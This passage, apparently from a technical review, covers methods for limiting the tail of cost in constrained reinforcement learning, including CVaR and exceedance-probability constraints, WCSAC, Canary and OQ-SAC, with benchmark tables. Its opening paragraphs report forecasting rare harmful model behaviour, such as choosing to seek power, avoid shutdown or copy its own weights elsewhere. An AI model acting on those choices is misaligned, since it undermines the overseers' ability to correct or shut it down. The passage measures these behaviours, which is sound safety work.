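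A more realistic but smaller experiment sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether a keyword appeared. The forecasts for the worst query had an average absolute error of 0.17, and 75% of them correctly predicted whether that query's probability of producing the keyword would exceed one half.

Another experiment used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights or other important information elsewhere. The researchers varied the instructions that set up the model as an assistant and forecast the highest probability of a harmful choice, with an average absolute error of 0.05. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the harmful choice more likely than not, the error was 0.14. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions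 may not match its behaviour elsewhere.

These forecasts are estimates with no guaranteed error rate. They assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which fails if people change their prompts in response to the model's refusals. They also assume that the ten highest scores already follow the straight line. The experiments extrapolated by at most three powers of ten, but forecasting from 1,000 queries to billions would require extrapolating by at least six.

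Jones and colleagues suggest that developers keep measuring the highest probability of the behaviour after release. They could then update the forecast with real queries and intervene before the behaviour is likely to appear.

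## Can a policy be trained to meet a tail criterion?

Researchers have trained policies to meet tail criteria in simulated locomotion and in simple navigation tasks. On navigation tasks with many hazards, training has mostly either failed or produced policies that earned almost none of the reward. Proofs that training will find the best acceptable policy cover only problems with a finite number of states.

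### Why a mean limit ignores the tail

The usual way to train under a mean limit is the Lagrangian method, the adjustable penalty on cost described earlier. The algorithm looks for a policy π and a multiplier λ that solve

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; E[R] - \lambda\,(E[C] - d),$$

where $R$ is the total reward of an episode. It alternates between two steps. It changes the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost, and then it updates the multiplier,

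$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar C - d)\big),$$

where $\bar C$ is the estimated mean cost and η is a small step size.

Policies B and C both have a mean cost of 10, so with a budget of 25 both give $\bar C - d = -15$, and λ falls by the same amount. The policy step also applies the same penalty, 10λ, to both. If C earns slightly more reward than B, the algorithm favors C, even though C's robot spends 1% of episodes entirely inside hazards. Yang and colleagues similarly note that, among policies within the mean budget, the method favors higher reward even if the costs have higher variance.

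An obvious fix is to update the multiplier using the CVaR of recent episodes' costs instead of their mean. The multiplier then rises when the worst episodes have high costs, but the larger penalty still applies equally to every step in a hazard, whether the visit is brief or long. Most tail-aware methods therefore also change what the penalty measures.

### Limiting how often episodes exceed the budget

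Scoring each episode 1 if it exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise turns an exceedance limit into a mean limit. But these scores give a sparse training signal. If 2% of episodes go over budget, the other 98% score 0, however close they came. Tangri and Calliess tried this with CPO, a standard algorithm for mean limits. With a 2% limit on exceedance and 30 seeds per task, CPO met the limit in no seeds on two tasks and in 7% of seeds on the third.

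Jung and colleagues instead limit the quantile of cost, which is equivalent, and approximate it by a sum over steps:

$$q_{1-\varepsilon} \approx E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(c_t + \tilde c_t)\Big].$$

Here ε is the share of episodes allowed to go over budget, and $\tilde c_t$ is an extra cost, positive or negative, that moves the expected total from the mean to the quantile. This cost gives more weight to steps that are likely to lead to a total near the quantile. Because it depends on the policy, the algorithm calculates it for the previous policy and changes the policy only a little at a time.

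The paper proves that a large enough improvement in the approximate objective also improves the true one, but not that the policy will end up within the limit. The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, and that the cost distribution is smooth and has no gaps. Policy B breaks the second assumption, since none of its episodes cost between 0 and 100. In three simplified navigation environments, the method nevertheless kept the exceedance probability close to its targets of 10% and 20%, compared with about 35% for a mean limit. The mean-limited policies earned the most reward.

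Under a limit of this kind, once an episode is over budget, further cost can't change whether it counts as a violation. A policy that tracks its cost so far then has no incentive to limit cost for the rest of the episode, but it would still have one under a CVaR limit.

The method that Tangri and Calliess propose, Canary, also limits the exceedance probability but works through the mean μ and standard deviation σ of cost. Cantelli's inequality, given earlier, limits the probability that cost exceeds its mean by a chosen amount. Applying it to the gap between the mean and the budget gives a constraint that guarantees the exceedance limit:

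$$\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1\Big)\sigma^2 \le (d - \mu)^2, \qquad \mu \le d.$$

For a 2% limit, the budget has to be at least seven standard deviations above the mean.

To control σ, the algorithm needs the mean of $C^2$, so it splits $C^2$ into a contribution from each step. A step that costs $c_t$ after an earlier total of $y_t$ adds $c_t^2 + 2y_tc_t$. If each step in a hazard costs 1, the first adds 1 and a step after 100 earlier ones adds 201. Each further step in the hazard therefore adds more than the last, unlike under the ordinary penalty, but the policy's inputs must include the cost so far.

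If costs are bounded and the algorithm's estimates are exact, the theory bounds how far a single update can take the policy past the Cantelli constraint. This bound grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1, and the experiments use γ = 1, so the theory gives no bound for them. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that no update is guaranteed to meet the exceedance limit itself.

The results below are for the 2% limit. EcoAnt is a four-legged robot with a limited battery, PointGoal is a version of the Goal task, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy tiles. CVaR-CPO is one of two algorithms in the comparison that limit CVaR.

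| Task | Budget | Canary: seeds within limit | Canary: reward | CVaR-CPO: seeds within limit | CVaR-CPO: reward | Reward without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 150 | 100% | 81 | 0% | 123 | 1,321 |
| PointGoal | 100 | 87% | 4.0 | 87% | 6.4 | 69.0 |
| IcyLake | 5.5 | 87% | 0.67 | 53% | 0.93 | 1.0 |

Canary was at least as reliable as every other method on each task, but on EcoAnt and PointGoal it earned about 94% less reward than an unconstrained policy. On those two tasks, no seed settled within the Cantelli constraint. The policies usually still met the 2% limit, because the constraint is much stricter than the limit it is meant to enforce.

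### Learning the distribution of future cost

Yang and colleagues' algorithm, WCSAC, uses a neural network called a critic to predict the mean $Q$ and the variance $V$ of the discounted future cost after each action in each state. If future cost follows a normal distribution, its CVaR is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = Q + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V},$$

where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal. For the worst 10%, this is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. The algorithm uses this figure in place of expected cost, both in the penalty and in the multiplier's update, and aims to keep it within budget at every step. No theorem guarantees that it will.

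The normal assumption can make the CVaR estimate too high or too low. For policy C, which has a standard deviation of 99.5, the formula gives a CVaR of 185 at the 10% level, but the true value is 100. At the 1% level it gives 275, but the true value is 1,000.

Yang and colleagues trained WCSAC to limit the worst 90%, 50% or 10% of future costs in the fixed-hazard task described earlier, where the budget was 15.

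| Algorithm | Share of outcomes limited | Mean cost | CVaR at 10% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | all | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC | worst 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC | worst 50% | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC | worst 10% | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

Only WCSAC's strictest setting brought the CVaR at 10% within budget, and it earned the least reward. But the mildest setting beat SAC-Lagrangian on both reward and tail cost, so lowering tail cost doesn't always reduce reward. When Jung and colleagues ran WCSAC in their three environments, it met the exceedance targets only in the simplest one. They attribute this to WCSAC's assumption that costs are normally distributed.

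Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic, from Keswani and colleagues, does not make that assumption. Its critic predicts the quantiles of future cost directly, and the penalty uses the average of the highest ones. The multiplier responds to the CVaR of cost over recent complete episodes instead of the critic's estimate, so a critic that underestimates the tail can't keep the multiplier low.

Keswani and colleagues prove that if the critic's quantiles have a root-mean-square error of $e$, its CVaR is wrong by at most $e/\sqrt{\alpha}$. With $\alpha$ at 10%, a quantile error of 10 could make the CVaR wrong by as much as 32, which is more than the budget of 25. The theorem doesn't limit $e$ or show that training produces a policy that meets the constraint.

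The algorithm had the lowest cost in seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but the benchmark table gives only mean costs. For HalfCheetah and Humanoid the mean was 0.00, so there was practically no tail. For the Goal task it was 16.93, so the CVaR at 10% could be anywhere from 17 to 169. In a driving simulator with a much stricter budget of 0.1, every algorithm's cost stayed above it.

### Why CVaR training wastes samples

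The standard way to optimise CVaR is to run a batch of episodes, select the worst ones and change the policy to make their actions less likely. With 20 episodes and a 10% tail, at most two episodes affect the update. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes three resulting problems.

Training on only the worst 10% of episodes has three drawbacks. First, the algorithm discards 90% of its data. Second, if the agent finds a good strategy, the algorithm learns nothing from that episode because it isn't among the worst. Earlier researchers named this "blindness to success". Third, the update weights each selected episode by its distance from the quantile. Even if the worst 10% of a robot's episodes all have the maximum cost of 1,000, the algorithm makes no change, because that distance is zero.

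Luo and Delage's remedy relies on CVaR being the average of the quantiles in the tail. They maximise

$$\omega\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha + (1-\omega)\,E_{\beta \sim U[0,\alpha]}\big[\text{VaR}_\beta\big],$$

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1, and β is a level drawn at random from the tail. The two terms are mathematically equal, so the goal doesn't change, but the algorithm estimates their gradients differently. A quantile at the start of an episode follows from quantiles at the next state, so the algorithm can learn it step by step from every episode, good or bad.

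One test used a maze where the shortest route crosses a square with a very noisy reward. Ordinary CVaR training failed to learn a reasonable policy because too many of the worst episodes tied. The combined method quickly learned to take the longer, safer route. It also had the best average over the worst 20% of episodes in a landing task and a balancing task.

The experiments concern the lower tail of reward and include no separate cost or budget. Luo and Delage chose tasks in which cautious behaviour is easy to recognise. It is not yet known whether the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting point. The method makes learning from the tail more efficient, but nobody has yet shown that it makes a cost limit easier to meet.

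### Where training comes with guarantees

According to Kim and colleagues, earlier algorithms with CVaR constraints guarantee only a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. Their own algorithm provably reaches the best policy, for CVaR and other spectral risk measures. For CVaR, it starts from the identity

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_b \Big\{ b + \frac{1}{\alpha}E\big[\max(0,\, C - b)\big] \Big\}.$$

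For a fixed $b$, this is a limit on an expected value, which is much easier to handle. The algorithm finds a good policy for each of many values of $b$ and gradually focuses on the value whose policy gets the highest reward within the limits. The policy again needs its cost so far as an input, because another step in a hazard matters only if the total will pass $b$. The proof requires finite numbers of states and actions and a policy that satisfies the limits by some margin. For robots with continuous positions, Kim and colleagues use neural networks and have only experimental evidence.

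In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) combine training with certification. They limit the probability that an episode's discounted cost exceeds the budget.

1. For every state and action, the algorithm samples the next state many times.
2. It adds the remaining budget to the state, rounding the budget down and each cost up.
3. Working back from the end of the episode, it calculates the highest probability of going over budget under any transition probabilities consistent with the samples.
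4. Among the policies for which this probability is within the limit, it selects the one with the highest estimated reward.

With high probability, the bound in the third step holds for every policy at once, because the uncertainty is in the transitions, which all the policies share. This method therefore needs no correction for the number of candidates, unlike the tests of candidate policies described earlier.

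The theorem applies only when there are finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't cover a robot with a continuous position. The tester must also be able to start the simulator from any state, and each action can have only a few possible next states. The proof assumes a planner that can carry out the fourth step, which may be a very hard computation.

Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulated power grid with a battery, allowing at most 15% of episodes to overload the lines too much. With 5,000 samples for each state and action, the method selected the best policy in all 60 trials. They also tried to guarantee the same 15% limit by setting a low limit on mean cost. That approach found no policy with up to 10,000 samples, and even with perfect knowledge of the grid, its policy earned about 0.2% less.

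A second version of their algorithm learns from sampled episodes without a model of the transitions. It then tests the resulting policy on fresh episodes and either accepts it or returns "unresolved". The test needs about 74,000 episodes for a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence. For a limit of 5%, the exact binomial test could achieve the same margin and confidence with roughly 7,000.

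### The tail in training is not the tail in testing

Tetteh and Fleming warn that the tail estimates inside these algorithms are not interchangeable with the tail of costs across complete test episodes. The critics in WCSAC and Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic estimate discounted future cost from one state and action, whereas a tester measures the undiscounted cost of whole episodes.

Discounting shrinks late costs, so it can hide a catastrophe. If a robot enters a hazard halfway through a 1,000-step episode and stays there, at a cost of 1 per step, the episode's total cost is 500. With a discount factor of 0.99, its discounted cost from the start is only 0.65.

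Estimating the tail separately for each state and averaging the results can also understate the tail over complete episodes. Suppose 90% of layouts are easy and always have a cost of 0, while 10% are hard and always have a cost of 100. The CVaR at 10% over complete episodes is 100. If the critic can recognise the layout, its tail estimates are 0 for easy layouts and 100 for hard ones, because the cost doesn't vary within either kind. Averaging these estimates over starting states gives 10, which is the mean cost. This matters in the Goal task, where much of the variation in cost comes from the layout.

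Keswani and colleagues avoid both problems by basing their multiplier on the costs of recent complete episodes. But those episodes come from earlier versions of the policy, which were still exploring. A policy trained to meet a tail criterion therefore needs the same tests as any other. For example, Tetteh and Fleming trained a version of WCSAC with a penalty on the worst 10% of future costs. Its policies for Hopper, a one-legged locomotion task, had an average CVaR at 10% of 180, about seven times the budget.

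### Stricter constraints among dense hazards

Standard algorithms with mean limits had large tails on navigation tasks, so Tetteh and Fleming tried stronger constraints on two of those tasks, PointGoal1 and PointButton1. They made 38 training runs, each with a single seed, using four families of methods and a budget of 25.

- Feasibility gating (13 runs): a critic predicts whether the robot can avoid future violations. The policy pursues reward where the critic predicts that it can, and elsewhere minimises the predicted violation. Some runs used the critic in a penalty instead.
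- Budget as state (4 runs): the policy's inputs include the share of the budget that remains. Once the robot has overspent, a penalty replaces the reward.
- Tail-driven multiplier (12 runs): the penalty is on expected cost, but the multiplier responds to the tail of the last ten episodes. For CVaR at 10%, this is simply the worst of the ten.
- Tail critic (9 runs): a critic predicts 32 quantiles of future cost in each state, and the penalty averages the highest ones.

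All four failed in the same way. As the penalty grew, reward fell towards zero, while the CVaR at 10% stayed above about 130 and often rose. Seventeen PointGoal1 policies, one of them unconstrained, went through the standard 100-episode test, and none met the tail budget. On PointButton1, the two families tested earned almost no reward at any setting, and their CVaRs stayed between 200 and 420. Among the methods with a multiplier, only those with λ close to zero kept a high reward, and their mean costs were far over budget.

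Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so that any penalty on hazards also discourages the task. That could explain the lost reward but not the remaining cost. A robot that started outside the hazards and never moved would earn no reward and incur no cost. The trained policies earned almost no reward and still had tail costs of at least five times the budget, so they did worse than standing still. These training methods therefore failed, and the runs don't show how much reward a tail-safe policy would have to give up.

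### Success in locomotion

On locomotion tasks, where the cost is the number of steps above a speed limit, the same researchers had much more success with OQ-SAC. Its critics predict quantiles of future cost, and its penalty averages the worst quarter of them. Tail penalties can make a policy too cautious, so while collecting data OQ-SAC shifts each action slightly in the direction that raises an optimistic estimate of reward minus penalty. The multiplier is fixed for each task.

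The table compares it with two algorithms that limit mean cost. A bold CVaR means every seed was within the budget of 25.

| Task | OQ-SAC: reward | OQ-SAC: CVaR at 10% | SAC-Lagrangian: reward | SAC-Lagrangian: CVaR at 10% | PPO-Lagrangian: reward | PPO-Lagrangian: CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | **0** | 3,255 | 597 | 3,146 | 581 |
| Hopper | 877 | **1.0** | 1,164 | 97 | 517 | 18 |
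| Ant | 2,656 | **0.9** | 2,909 | **6.1** | 171 | 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | **6.8** | 551 | 54 |

OQ-SAC met the tail limit on every seed in three of the four tasks. On HalfCheetah, it eliminated the tail with half as much training as SAC-Lagrangian, but its reward was 12% lower. On four navigation tasks, none of the three algorithms met the tail limit.

The success in locomotion doesn't seem to depend on penalising the tail. Tetteh and Fleming retrained OQ-SAC on HalfCheetah and Hopper with a penalty on mean predicted cost, and then with the tail penalty but without the shift in actions. Both versions were tail-safe on every seed. On Hopper, where all versions had the same amount of training, they earned 1,246 and 1,162, compared with 877 for the full method. All versions used the same hand-picked multipliers, which may have mattered more than either component.

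Tightening the mean limit alone also worked in some cases. With the limit lowered from 25 to 10, SAC-Lagrangian produced a tail-safe policy for HalfCheetah, though its reward was only 1,693. With a limit of 5, both SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian produced tail-safe policies for Hopper, and the PPO-Lagrangian policy earned a reward of 1,319, more than OQ-SAC's average. PPO-Lagrangian did not produce a tail-safe policy for HalfCheetah at any limit tested. Each run used one seed, so these results show that the approach can work but not how reliably.

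### What might explain the difference

Tetteh and Fleming argue that training can control the tail when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In 200 test episodes per task, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every episode on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% on Walker2d, and the safe episodes had median rewards above 2,900. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost no reward. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high reward, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

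Part of this explanation is true by definition. A policy that exceeds the budget in more than 10% of its episodes always fails on CVaR at 10%, so frequent safe episodes are part of what tail safety means and can't explain it. The reward in safe episodes is more informative, but it can also mislead. In the earlier comparison of hazard counts, the robot facing eight hazards earned 27.7 in its safe episodes and 26.8 overall. Those episodes may have been safe because the layouts were easy, not because the robot drove more carefully.

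Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that task type also confounds the comparison. At least one method controlled the tail in every locomotion task, but none did in any navigation task. A running robot can obey a speed limit by slowing down, and it faces much the same situation in every episode, whereas a navigating robot gets a new layout each time. The rewards and multipliers also differ between the two groups. The hazard-count comparison stayed within one task, but none of its settings was tail-safe, so it couldn't show where control becomes possible.

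Other experiments suggest that navigation itself isn't the obstacle. WCSAC met its tail limit when the hazards never moved, and Jung and colleagues met their exceedance targets in simplified environments, some with random goals. Canary usually met a 2% exceedance limit on a version of the Goal task, but its budget was 100 and it earned very little reward.
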